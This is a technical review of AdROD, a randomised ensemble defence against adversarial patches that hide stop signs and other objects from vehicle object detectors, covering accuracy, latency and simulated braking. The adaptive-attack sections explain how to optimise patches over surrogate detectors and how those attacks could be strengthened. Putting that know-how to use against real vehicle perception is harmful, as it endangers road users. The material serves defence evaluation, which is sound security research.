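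The ablation allows a rough comparison of the protection and accuracy loss from β and P. Varying the weights with β = 1 lowered the ASR by 9.2 percentage points and mAP50 by 1.8 points, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Shuffling alone lowered them by 20.7 and 8.6 points, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. Changing the weights therefore gives more protection for each point of accuracy lost, but that protection soon reaches its limit. On average over values of β from 0 to 2, adding the shuffle lowered the ASR by a further 26.3 percentage points and mAP by 10.5 points. These losses all come from affirmative fusion, so they overstate the loss in AdROD-I.

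The number of detectors (K) affected both protection and accuracy more than the uncertainty quota (Q) did. Because extra detectors also take more computing time, Wu and colleagues suggest choosing K first and using Q for finer adjustment.

They chose these settings using the same COCO validation images they used to measure the final clean accuracy. The reported loss may therefore be too small, though probably only slightly, since there are so few settings.

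### Comparison with other defences

The next table compares the finished AdROD-I with other defences on clean COCO images. The last column, mAP50:95, is the stricter COCO figure.

| Defence | Precision | Recall | mAP50 | mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 0.515 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| SAC | 0.667 | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.369 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.662 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.369 |
| AdROD-I | 0.646 | 0.508 | 0.541 | 0.358 |
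| Adversarial training, stop signs | 0.634 | 0.503 | 0.539 | 0.346 |
| Adversarial training, people | 0.642 | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.344 |
| JPEG compression | 0.656 | 0.492 | 0.537 | 0.348 |
| LGS | 0.613 | 0.436 | 0.472 | 0.301 |

AdROD-I loses 2.1 points of mAP50, nearly 4% of the undefended score. Its mAP50 is only 0.2 points higher than that of adversarial training, although Wu and colleagues describe its accuracy as superior. Training the same networks again could easily reverse that difference. The advantage is clearer in mAP50:95, at 1.2 to 1.4 points, probably because AdROD-I uses the base detector's more precise boxes wherever it can.

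Most of AdROD-I's loss seems to come from false positives, since precision falls by 2.0 points and recall by 0.7. If these averages applied to one set of 1,000 objects, the undefended detector would find 515 and report about 258 false positives, while AdROD-I would find 508 and report about 278.

SAC and ObjectSeeker lose only 0.4 and 0.5 points of mAP50, much less than AdROD-I. But a defence that rarely changes the image will have little effect on clean accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues found that SAC tends to remove only small areas. SAC left the ASR on patched stop signs unchanged, and ObjectSeeker reduced it only modestly. On traffic lights, however, SAC had both a lower ASR and better clean accuracy than AdROD-I.

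Faster R-CNN lost about 12% of its mAP50, three times the relative loss with YOLO, though Wu and colleagues call the drop modest. Its mAP50 fell from 0.252 to 0.223 with two generated detectors and to 0.222 with three or four. Almost all of the loss appears with the first two detectors, so false alarms accumulating as the ensemble grows are unlikely to be the main cause. In Faster R-CNN, AdROD also changes the final layers that classify and refine the boxes, which may explain part of the difference from YOLO.

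### AdROD-II has no clean score

AdROD-II has no COCO result, because COCO contains single photographs and this mode needs video. Its clean accuracy should be close to the base detector's, because that detector normally runs alone. Wu and colleagues say that AdROD-II avoids the loss caused by the ensemble, but they give no mAP to confirm it.

Any loss would come from false activations. Suppose the base detector mistakes a poster for a stop sign, then suddenly stops detecting it. The ensemble then starts and, as in affirmative fusion, restores the sign if any one of its detectors reports a matching box. If each detector independently has a 10% chance of making the same mistake, the ensemble again has a 65% chance of restoring the false sign in a given frame. Wu and colleagues expect that the ensemble will usually find nothing in such cases, but they do not report how often that happens.

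Hyper3Def+ shows that false activations can reduce clean accuracy. Its attack detector sometimes started the ensemble on clean scenes, and average precision was then 77.3%, compared with 83.4% for the undefended system. A correction using the original detector raised it to 83.2%.

In a driving simulation without a patch, the vehicle stopped safely at a stop sign with either AdROD mode at every speed tested, from 20 to 40 km/h. The simulation did not measure how often AdROD-II would make a car brake for a sign that is not there. Running it on hours of ordinary driving video, and counting the false activations and the false boxes they produce, would show this.

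### What an average can hide

COCO's mAP gives its 80 classes equal weight. A 2.1-point drop in mAP could mean that every class loses 2.1 points, or that eight classes lose 21 points and the others lose nothing. If average precision fell by 20 points for stop signs alone, mAP would fall by only 0.25 points. Wu and colleagues don't report results by class or object size.

Ensembles can raise accuracy on some classes while lowering it on others. *Consensus Focus for Object Detection and Minority Classes* (Valle Salgado, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier ensemble methods improved results for small or rare categories but worsened them for the rest. In the PASCAL VOC test by Casado-García and Heras, mAP rose by 8 points, but the score for trains fell from 0.79 to 0.78.

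AdROD-I could lose accuracy on clean images when a more confident box from the ensemble overrides the base detector's label. For example, the system might relabel a correctly detected truck as a car. Such errors would occur mostly between classes that look alike, and they could greatly reduce accuracy on a rare class.

The shuffle probably affects small objects most. Its largest shift, three pixels, is a quarter of the width of a 12-pixel-wide sign but 3% of a 100-pixel-wide one. On clean images, the base detector should still find most of the small objects that the ensemble misses. Under attack, the base detector may fail, leaving the system dependent on the detectors that run on the shuffled image. This may partly explain why AdROD protected the small signs in the vehicle challenge less well than the larger ones in the team's own outdoor test.

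COCO also consists of everyday photographs, many taken indoors, so a loss of 2.1 points on it doesn't measure how many extra false detections of signs or pedestrians a car would make on a busy street.

### Does protection have to cost accuracy?

Theory gives some reason to expect a loss of clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations from work on faint perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict inherently for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that are useful on clean images but that small perturbations easily disrupt. Fine texture could cause a similar conflict with patches, because detectors use it to recognise objects, many patches also depend on it, and the shuffle disrupts the texture of both.

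Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that defences based on random changes to the input are flawed. In a talk on the work, Gao described a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A network is invariant if it gives the same answer whatever random change the image undergoes. Invariance preserves clean accuracy but makes the random changes less able to disrupt an attack.

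AdROD reduces this conflict by training each detector for its own shuffle instead of for all shuffles. Some conflict may remain, because as a detector gets better at compensating for its shuffle, the detector and shuffle together may behave more like the base detector, which the patch already fools.

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the method. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that adversarially trained image classifiers had substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones of the same architecture. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a detector that limits how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in the image. It resists faint attacks better than a standard detector but has a lower clean mAP50, and tightening the limit increases both the resistance and the loss of mAP50.

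A better training method can considerably reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compared two ways of training networks to recognise where a photograph was taken. On one network, the new method scored 47.3 under attack while losing 4.6 points on clean images. Plain adversarial training exceeded that score only after losing 14.3 points on clean images. The task and attacks differ from those in the AdROD tests, but the result shows that a large loss under one training method may be avoidable with another.

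Running several detectors does not necessarily reduce accuracy either. Xu and colleagues trained four LiDAR detectors separately and combined them, which raised clean average precision from 83.4% to 87.4%. But that ensemble never changed, and it protected much less well than Hyper3Def against an attacker who had copies of it.

AdROD also keeps an unchanged base detector, so it does not need one set of weights that works well on both clean and attacked images. It loses accuracy on clean images because it cannot identify every clean frame with certainty and use the base detector alone on those frames. Better fusion could reduce this loss.

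AdROD-I fills its uncertainty quota of ten anchors in every frame, even when the disagreement is small and no patch is present. Requiring a minimum level of disagreement would let the system leave the quota empty on clean frames with little disagreement. Wu and colleagues do not report testing such a minimum, and setting it too high would lose some of the attacked signs that the quota now recovers.

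## Is it fast enough for a moving vehicle?

A car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres every 100 ms, so a defence must recover a hidden stop sign early enough for the car to brake. Whether AdROD can do this depends on its mode, the car's speed and the onboard computer.

### Where the time goes

Wu and colleagues express computing time in units of λ, the time the undefended YOLO detector takes to process one image. In the table, K is the fixed number of detectors AdROD-I generates for each frame, and k is the number AdROD-II runs before it stops.

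| Step | AdROD-I | AdROD-II, ensemble on | AdROD-II, ensemble off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating weights | 0.169K | 0.169k | – |
| Shuffling pixels | 0.041K | 0.041k | – |
| Running the generated detectors | 0.938K | 1.000k | – |
| Watching for lost objects | – | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Merging results | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole frame | 1.63 + 1.148K | 1.03 + 1.21k | 1.03 |

The merging row presumably includes the base detector, which runs on every frame but appears nowhere else in the table. The other 0.63λ in AdROD-I would then cover ranking the anchors by disagreement, removing duplicate boxes and merging the two sets.

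With ten detectors, AdROD-I takes 1.148 × 10 + 1.63 = 13.11λ, or 185 ms per frame (5.4 frames per second) on a Jetson AGX Xavier. AdROD-II takes 1.03λ when its ensemble is off and runs at 68.7 frames per second. Under attack it takes 5.08λ on average, or 72 ms per frame (13.9 frames per second). Since running k generated detectors takes (1.21k + 1.03)λ, AdROD-II runs about 3.3 of them on an average attacked frame.

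These speeds don't quite fit the 66.9 frames per second that Wu and colleagues report for the undefended detector, because AdROD-II cannot be faster than the detector it contains. All three AdROD speeds imply that λ is about 14.1 ms, or 71 frames per second, so the calculations below use that value.

Generating new weights no longer takes most of the time. It takes about 2.4 ms per detector, whereas fMTD needed minutes to retrain each network. Running the detectors accounts for 82% of the time each one adds to AdROD-I. The device could generate weights before a frame arrives, since the random numbers do not depend on the image, but this would save only 1.7λ of the 13.1λ.

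### The average frame and the slowest frame

Wu and colleagues point out that AdROD-II's average speed under attack meets a 100 ms deadline for perception. The average of 72 ms does meet it. But a frame that needs all ten detectors takes

1.21 × 10 + 1.03 = 13.13λ

or about 186 ms, nearly twice the deadline. Four detectors take 83 ms, and five take almost exactly 100 ms.

Wu and colleagues give an average but no percentiles, so we can't tell how often a frame is late. If three quarters of attacked frames needed one detector and the rest needed all ten, the average would be 4.96λ, close to the measured value, and a quarter of the frames would miss the deadline. If every frame needed three or four detectors, the average would be similar, but no frame would be late.

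The deadline comes from *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which sets a stricter requirement. It allows 100 ms for everything from the camera image to the driving decision, because the fastest human reactions take 100 to 150 ms. After detection, the car must still track the objects, combine them with its own position and plan a path. On average, AdROD-II leaves 28 ms for these steps.

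Lin and colleagues also judge a system by its tail latency, the time within which nearly all frames finish, because a single late result can be dangerous. They suggest using the 99.99th percentile or even the worst case. At ten frames per second, the 99.99th percentile allows one late frame about every 17 minutes. AdROD-II running on the Xavier would probably fail this test during an attack, because even a few frames that need five or more detectors would be too many.

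Using at most four detectors would keep detection under 100 ms in either mode, with AdROD-I taking 88 ms. But for YOLO, Wu and colleagues found that adding detectors improved protection until there were about ten. Running all ten within 100 ms would require a computer nearly twice as fast as the Xavier, and an even faster one to leave time for tracking and planning.

### How far the car travels while it waits

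At 40 km/h, the car travels about 2.1 metres during the 185 ms that AdROD-I needs for one frame. AdROD-II also has to wait for several missed detections before it starts the ensemble. The table converts the waiting times from the outdoor test into distances travelled after the last frame in which the base detector found the sign, assuming 20 frames per second.

| Missed frames before the ensemble starts | ASR in the outdoor test | Delay | Distance at 40 km/h |
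|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 50 ms | 0.6 m |
| 3 | 0.058 | 150 ms | 1.7 m |
| 5 | 0.079 | 250 ms | 2.8 m |

Starting the ensemble after a single missed frame gives the best protection but wastes computing time. The base detector occasionally loses a real object for a moment, and almost every such loss triggered the ensemble. Wu and colleagues chose three frames as a compromise.

While the ensemble then looks for the sign on the Xavier, the car travels another 0.8 metres for an average attacked frame, or 2.1 metres for one that needs all ten detectors. In the slower case, the car travels about 3.7 metres in total between the last normal detection and the recovered one.

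AdROD-II measures its wait in frames, so the wait gets longer when the system slows down. At five frames per second, three frames last 600 ms, during which the car travels 6.7 metres. At 68.7 frames per second, they last only 44 ms, but a brief failure is then more likely to start the ensemble. For example, a reflection that hides a sign for 100 ms would affect about seven frames at that rate, compared with about two at 20 frames per second. Setting the wait in milliseconds would avoid this dependence on frame rate.

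### Stopping at a simulated stop sign

To test whether these delays matter, Wu and colleagues used OpenCDA, software for automated driving, with the driving simulator CARLA. A car approached a stop sign carrying a SysAdv patch at a constant speed between 20 and 40 km/h. The system updated its detections and its control of the car 20 times per second.

The car began to brake after it detected the sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive, so that a single false detection would not stop it. It slowed to 5 km/h and then halted before the line. The team recorded a safe stop if the car halted before the line, a marginal stop if it halted on the line or slightly beyond, and a missed stop if it never confirmed the sign.

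Without a defence, the results got much worse as speed increased. AdROD-I had no missed stops at any speed. AdROD-II had none up to 35 km/h and rare ones at 40 km/h, where the car passed through the scene in fewer frames and the tracker had less time to establish the sign's path.

A faster car also has less time to correct a mistake. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 3 metres to stop from 20 km/h and about 12 metres from 40 km/h. If the detector finds a patched sign only at close range, the slower car may still stop in time.

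Both modes stopped the car much further from the line than the undefended system did. Between 20 and 35 km/h, AdROD-II stopped it slightly further away than AdROD-I. AdROD-II looks for the sign at a predicted position once its ensemble starts, whereas AdROD-I may recover the sign late if its detectors do not yet disagree enough. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I stopped the car further away because the car travelled too far while AdROD-II was waiting.

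The team also varied the patch's brightness to match the simulated daylight:

L′ = (1 − ζ) · L_patch + ζ · L_matched

L_patch is the original lightness of a point on the patch, and L_matched is its lightness after adjustment to the surroundings. If L_patch is 80 and L_matched is 40, the default ζ of 0.5 gives a lightness of 60. Raising ζ to match the patch more closely to its surroundings weakened the attack, but at 40 km/h the undefended car still missed over half its stops at ζ = 0.6 and more than 10% at ζ = 1. Neither AdROD mode missed a stop at these higher settings.

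The Xavier could not keep up with the simulation, which updates 20 times per second and so allows 50 ms per frame. AdROD-I needs 185 ms, and AdROD-II averages 72 ms under attack. AdROD-I would need a computer about 3.7 times as fast to meet that limit.

A second set of simulations was closer to the real hardware. The car's controls still updated 20 times per second, but the detections updated less often, and the controller used the most recent result. At 20 to 30 km/h, both modes had almost no missed or marginal stops at any update rate. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed no stops, but AdROD-II had more missed and marginal stops at five to ten updates per second, because the longer gaps made it harder to track the sign and notice when it disappeared.

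AdROD-I was therefore the safer mode at 40 km/h, even at about the processing speed the Xavier can achieve. However, Wu and colleagues do not say whether their simulation delayed each result by the time needed to compute it or only reduced the number of updates. If the Xavier processes frames one after another, each result is 185 ms old when it arrives and 370 ms old when the next one replaces it, by which time the car has travelled 4.1 metres.

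These tests cover one kind of patch, one traffic situation and speeds up to 40 km/h. At 60 km/h, the car would need about 28 metres to stop with the same braking, so it would have to recognise the sign from much further away.

### What the other defences cost

The next table compares AdROD with the defences that Wu and colleagues tested. They report computational demand in λ. The times and distances depend on the same ratios holding on the Xavier.

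| Defence | Cost | Time per frame | Distance at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or adversarial training | 1λ | 14 ms | 0.2 m |
| AdROD-II, ensemble off | 1.03λ | 15 ms | 0.2 m |
| LGS (image filtering) | 1.1λ | 16 ms | 0.2 m |
| AdROD-II, average under attack | 5.08λ | 72 ms | 0.8 m |
| SAC | 5.6λ | 79 ms | 0.9 m |
| JPEG compression | 6.7λ | 95 ms | 1.1 m |
| AdROD-I, ten detectors | 13.11λ | 185 ms | 2.1 m |
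| ObjectSeeker | 96.6λ | 1,365 ms | 15.2 m |

Wu and colleagues describe λ as independent of the device, but this is only approximately true. JPEG encoding runs on the main processor, so a faster graphics processor would reduce λ without speeding up the encoding.

Adversarial training is the strongest competitor on speed, since it adds no computing time after deployment and protected about as well as AdROD for stop signs. For traffic lights, SAC outperformed AdROD-I and took less than half as long. AdROD-I's extra computing time is easier to justify for people and cars, where it had the lowest attack success rates in the comparison.

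ObjectSeeker is slow because it has to run the detector on every masked copy of the image. Other certified defences have the same problem.

### Certified robustness, accuracy and computation

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way trade-off among certified robustness, clean accuracy and computation in image classifiers. It traces the trade-off to the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect one internal feature of the network.

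Small receptive fields limit the damage from a patch. For a square patch p pixels wide, the number of affected features along each side is at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. A patch 32 pixels wide can affect eight features along each side if r is 33 and s is 8, but only six if r is 17. The disadvantage is that each feature contains less information, which lowers clean accuracy.

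Masking defences such as PatchCleanser keep large receptive fields. They are more accurate than defences with small receptive fields, but they must run the whole network many times. PatchCURE combines the two methods by running the early layers once with small receptive fields, then masking different groups of their features and repeating only the remaining layers.

The table shows results on ImageNet for a vision transformer with 12 main layers. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the method guarantees the correct label wherever the attacker places a square patch covering 2% of the image.

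| Version | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for one image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 83.7% | 0% | 7.5 ms | 361 MB |
| Masking after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 10.3 ms | 362 MB |
| Masking after layer 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 21.1 ms | 516 MB |
| Masking after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 32.4 ms | 518 MB |
| Masking the image itself, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 433.3 ms | 2,182 MB |

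The fastest version is 42 times as fast as the most robust one, but its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower and its certified accuracy is 17.4 points lower. In batches of four, it processes almost as many images per second as the undefended network, but it takes 37% longer to process a single image, and that delay matters more for a car.

AdROD has a similar trade-off, but it cannot easily reuse early layers as PatchCURE does, because each detector receives a differently shuffled image. Sharing those layers would require removing the shuffle or moving it deeper into the network.

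PatchCURE reports times for classifiers running on an Nvidia RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card, so these times do not show how fast a certified detector would run in a car. Xiang and colleagues leave versions for small embedded computers to future work.

### Running the costly defence only when needed

Like AdROD-II, *ARES* (2025) saves computation by using a robust mode only during an attack. It normally runs a fast detector with little protection and switches to a slower, certifiably robust one when it detects a patch attack. In experiments, this increased the frame rate by up to 8.9 times over the baseline.

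ARES also includes a method for checking in advance whether the computer can finish all its tasks on time, even while it changes modes. Among randomly generated task sets, the share that passed was 40.8% to 62.9% higher than with the baseline. Wu and colleagues report no such analysis for AdROD-II.

Switching saves little computation during an attack. If 1% of frames are under attack, AdROD-II uses about 1.07λ per frame on average over a whole journey. But the car still needs enough computing capacity for the attacked frames, some of which may take 13.13λ.

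*CF-DETR* (2025) divides each detection task into a coarse part, which must finish before the deadline, and an optional fine part that improves accuracy. AdROD-II could similarly reserve time for the base detector and two generated ones, which would take 49 ms on the Xavier, and run the others only if time remained. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

An attacker may also try to slow the detector down, so frame rates measured on ordinary images may be too optimistic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, trained detectors to resist such attacks and restored their speed from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX. An attacker might also try to trigger AdROD-II's ensemble when it isn't needed.

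### Memory, energy and other tasks

Wu and colleagues report AdROD's parameter count but not its memory use while running. The 17 million parameters of the base detector and hypernetwork occupy about 68 MB at 32 bits each. AdROD-II needs only one modified detector in memory at a time. If AdROD-I kept all ten of its modified detectors in memory, their weights would add about 290 MB, and images and intermediate results would add more. Generating and running the detectors one at a time would avoid most of this additional memory use.

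They also give no measurements of energy or temperature. At five frames per second, the Xavier would be busy about 7% of the time with the undefended detector and about 93% with AdROD-I. Computing time would rise thirteenfold, but energy use would probably rise less because the board uses some power even when idle. AdROD-II should use little extra energy in ordinary driving.

Any extra power also creates heat. Lin and colleagues estimate that a car's air conditioning uses 77 W to remove the heat from a 100 W computer. In their example, a computer with one main processor and three graphics cards at full load reduced an electric car's range by 6%, or by 11.5% with storage and cooling included. The Xavier is a much smaller computer, so these figures show how cooling adds to power use but don't estimate how much AdROD would use.

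The detector must also share the computer with other tasks. In the driving system that Lin and colleagues built, object detection, tracking and finding the car's position together took more than 94% of the computation. The published frame rates for AdROD do not show how fast it would run alongside tracking and positioning.

Several cameras would add to the load. Suppose a car has six cameras, each delivering ten frames per second, and one Xavier processes them all. With its ensemble off, AdROD-II would use 87% of the available time. If one camera then saw a patched sign and its frames took the average 72 ms each, the computer would need about 1.45 seconds to process each second of video. It would have to drop nearly a third of the frames, leaving about seven per second from each camera if it dropped them evenly. That rate is within the range where AdROD-II began to miss more stops at 40 km/h.

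## Can an attacker who knows the defence still succeed?

The AdROD results so far come from patches computed on an undefended detector. An attacker who has AdROD's software can generate any number of imitation detectors and look for one patch that works on all of them. When Wu and colleagues tried this on stop signs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 0.195 to 0.257. However, some of their figures suggest that the attacks were weaker than they could have been, so 0.257 is not a safe upper limit.

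### One patch for a whole family of detectors

The attacker cannot know which random numbers, z, the car will draw. They can still look for the patch that works best on average over all possible draws:

P* = arg min over P of { α · E[L_conf(f_z(T_z(X′)))] + L_colours(P) }

Here f_z is the detector generated from z, and T_z is its pixel shuffle. The average E is now over z as well as images and views, so this is expectation over transformation (EOT) extended to random detectors.

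At each step, the attacker generates a surrogate ensemble of S detectors and averages their gradients. Suppose brightening one pixel of the patch changes the detection confidence for the sign by +0.02, −0.05, −0.03 and −0.02 on four generated detectors. The average change is −0.02, so the attacker brightens the pixel, even though this makes the patch slightly less effective against the first detector.

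Keeping the current weights secret helps only if the detectors have different weaknesses. If one patch hides a sign from 80% of the detectors the hypernetwork can generate, it has an 80% chance of hiding the sign from the secret detector, and knowing the weights could raise that chance by at most 20 percentage points. If the best patch works on only 10% of the detectors, knowing the weights could raise the attacker's chance by up to 90 points.

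Secrecy matters even less when the patch is printed. The attacker has to print it before the car arrives, and AdROD draws new random numbers for every frame, so even if the car broadcast its current weights, the attacker could not print a new patch in time to use them. Protection against a printed patch therefore comes from the variety among the detectors.

### What happened to earlier randomised defences

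Many randomised defences had less variety than their designers thought. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single machine learning conference. The attacker knew everything about each defence except the random numbers, as in the strongest attack on AdROD. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which misdirect the attacker's search even though successful attacks exist. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven defences completely and the other partially.

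One defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and another randomly resized and padded the image. Attacks that averaged gradients over many random draws reduced the accuracy of both to 0%, while changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 256 brightness levels. An adversarially trained classifier with no randomness kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of the same size.

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that researchers now expect designers of random defences to check for this problem. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a defence can pass the usual checks and still be weak.

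By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 of them in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

Two of the 13 defences resemble reconfigurable networks. One trained the members of an ensemble to differ, and the other, EMPIR, combined networks of different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues list optimising the attack better as one of the lessons from EMPIR and the only lesson from the other defence. This can mean using a different search method or running more steps.

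These results are all for classifiers, and most involve faint changes to the image. AdROD also uses ten detectors to look for each sign, so a patch that fools most of them can still fail. But these results show that a team's adaptive test of its own defence can make the defence look much stronger than it is.

### AdROD's adaptive tests

Wu and colleagues tested attackers with four levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker has only the base detector. The other three also have a set of detectors that AdROD previously generated, the hypernetwork, or both. Each of these three averages the hiding loss over the base detector and either two or ten surrogates.

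The table shows the ASR of the finished patches on the undefended detector and on AdROD-I.

| What the attacker has | Surrogates | ASR, undefended | ASR, AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector only | 0 | 0.728 | 0.195 |
| Base detector and old generated detectors | 2 | 0.625 | 0.241 |
| Base detector and old generated detectors | 10 | 0.326 | 0.184 |
| Base detector and hypernetwork | 2 | 0.621 | 0.257 |
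| Base detector and hypernetwork | 10 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| All of these | 2 | 0.628 | 0.245 |
| All of these | 10 | 0.234 | 0.169 |

With two surrogates, the adaptive patches did somewhat better against AdROD-I than the ordinary patch. The largest increase, from 0.195 to 0.257, corresponds to about 16 of the 256 stop-sign images. The three better-informed attackers differ by only a few images, which may be due to chance, especially as Wu and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

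An ASR of 0.257 could mean that every image has a 25.7% chance of failure with each new draw, or that the same 25.7% of images fail with every draw. In the first case, the probability of missing a sign ten frames in a row would be about one in 800,000, while in the second, the detector would keep missing the same signs however often the weights changed. The first case is unlikely, given the earlier evidence that the detectors tend to fail on the same images. Running AdROD-I many times on the same images would show which case is closer to the truth.

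### Why did ten surrogates do worse than two?

The patches made with ten surrogates were weak, which is the most puzzling result in the table. When the attacker had the hypernetwork, these patches hid the sign from the undefended detector in at most 23.4% of images, compared with about 62% for patches made with two surrogates. They also did worse against AdROD-I than the ordinary patch, which an attacker can make without knowing about the defence.

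Wu and colleagues explain that a larger ensemble makes the attacker's task harder because one patch has to hide the sign from more detectors. This is reasonable if the ten detectors stay the same throughout the search, but the attacker rebuilds the surrogate ensemble at each step. If that means generating new detectors every time, even an attack with two surrogates uses 2,000 different detectors over 1,000 steps. Using ten surrogates per step should then give a steadier estimate of the same average across detectors, which would normally help the attacker.

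The search may therefore have been too weak, for example because it stopped too early. Wu and colleagues do not report how the loss changed during the search, so this is an inference. An attacker with more knowledge can always fall back on the ordinary patch, so a well-run adaptive attack should never do worse than 0.195. Athalye and colleagues list a similar result, in which an attacker with less access does better than one with more, as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The earlier tests by Song and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues also support the inference, because surrogates made the attacks in those tests more successful.

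The averaging is another possible explanation. If the base detector and the surrogates count equally, the base detector's share of the loss is one third with two surrogates but only one eleventh with ten. The search would then give little weight to fooling the base detector. AdROD-I almost always keeps what the base detector finds, so a patch that fails on the base detector nearly always fails on AdROD-I too. With the hypernetwork and ten surrogates, this alone would have limited the ASR on AdROD-I to about 0.222.

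Because of this limit, it also helps to know how often AdROD-I failed to recover a sign that the base detector had missed. The answer depends on how many of these signs both systems miss even without a patch. Wu and colleagues do not report this, so the table compares two assumptions. The second, 15%, is about the highest rate that the results allow.

| Patch computed on | Share not recovered, if no signs are missed without a patch | Share not recovered, if 15% are missed without a patch |
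|---|---|---|
| Base detector only | 27% | 8% |
| Base detector and two surrogates from the hypernetwork | 41% | 23% |
| Base detector and ten surrogates from the hypernetwork | 69% | 4% |

Under either assumption, the generated detectors were worse at recovering signs from the two-surrogate patch than from the ordinary one. The interpretation of the ten-surrogate result depends on how many signs the detectors miss without a patch. If they miss few, the attack had become good at fooling the generated detectors and failed mainly because it did too little to fool the base detector. If they miss many, the patch was weak.

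### Which tests would decide

The attack also lowers the detectors' average confidence, which is the wrong goal against AdROD-I because one confident detector is enough to recover the sign. If nine detectors give a sign a confidence of 0.05 and the tenth gives it 0.60, the average is only 0.105, but AdROD-I keeps the sign. If all ten give it 0.25, the average is more than twice as high, but AdROD-I misses the sign because every score is below the threshold of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences had seemed strong because the attacker's loss was a similarly poor measure of success.

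A few further measurements would show whether AdROD or a weak search kept the success rates low:

- The ASR on unpatched stop signs would separate the patch's effect from ordinary misses.
- The ASR on each surrogate, and on newly generated detectors, would show whether the search failed from the start or produced a patch that did not transfer.
- Longer searches with different numbers of surrogates would show whether the attack was still improving when it stopped.
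- An attack aimed at the most confident detector, including the base detector, would match AdROD-I's own rules more closely.
- Larger patches should eventually hide almost every sign. If they did not, the search itself would probably be at fault.

Wu and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing if the attack success rate stayed near 0.2 in all the tests with ordinary-sized patches. If the rate rose to 0.5, AdROD would still make attacks harder, but most of its measured advantage would depend on attackers not adapting.

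The tests should also cover other objects and printed patches. The published adaptive tests used only stop signs with patches pasted in digitally. Ordinary patches succeeded more often on cars than on stop signs, so an adaptive attack on cars would start from a higher success rate.

### Hiding the disagreement as well

AdROD-I pays special attention to places where its detectors disagree, and an attacker may try to suppress this signal. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding a second penalty to the hiding loss:

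α_dis · Var(o₁, …, o_S)

where o₁ to o_S are the sign's objectness scores in the S surrogates and α_dis sets the strength of the penalty.

Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the hypernetwork and two surrogates, the most successful combination in the earlier test, and tried six penalty strengths from 0.1 to 100. At every strength, the patch was less successful against AdROD-I than it was with no penalty. Strong penalties also weakened it against the undefended detector. They conclude that hiding the sign conflicts with making the detectors agree.

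A patch can both hide the sign and make the detectors agree, because detectors that all give the sign a score near zero also agree. But the penalty for disagreement is just as low when both surrogates score the sign 0.9, so it can steer the search towards patches that don't hide the sign. Tramèr and colleagues advise leaving out extra loss terms unless the attack needs them.

This hiding attack probably doesn't need to control the variance, because AdROD-I's disagreement rule can save a sign only if at least one detector gives it a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5. A patch that pushes every detector's confidence below 0.3 defeats the rule whatever the variance. The experiment shows that this penalty did not help, but it is little evidence of how well AdROD-I would withstand a better hiding attack.

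### Patches that transfer between detectors

Other work suggests that quite different detectors share weaknesses. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, an attack that optimises one patch against several detectors at once. It adjusts how much each detector counts during the search and varies the image to imitate different viewing conditions.

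The table gives each detector's mAP on COCO photographs with a patch on the objects. Lower values mean a stronger attack, and the plain grey patch shows the effect of covering part of an object.

| Patch computed on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey patch, no attack | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 | 54.2 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 29.3 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 | 28.3 | 29.0 | 28.5 |
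| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 28.3 |
| All three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 | 27.7 |

Each patch made on two detectors also worked on the third, where mAP was 13 to 31 points lower than with the grey patch. Adding a third detector to the search made the average attack slightly stronger. The attack showed no sign of the collapse that Wu and colleagues saw when they moved from two surrogates to ten, but this test used only three detectors. The patch made on all three detectors doesn't test transfer, because no detector was left out.

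AdROD's generated detectors all start from the same base, so they are likely to share more weaknesses than YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, which have different architectures. The pixel shuffle may reduce this overlap. AdvAD's surrogates received unshuffled images, and Zhu and colleagues did not test a network that changes during use. They provided example photographs from their tests with printed patches but no success rates.

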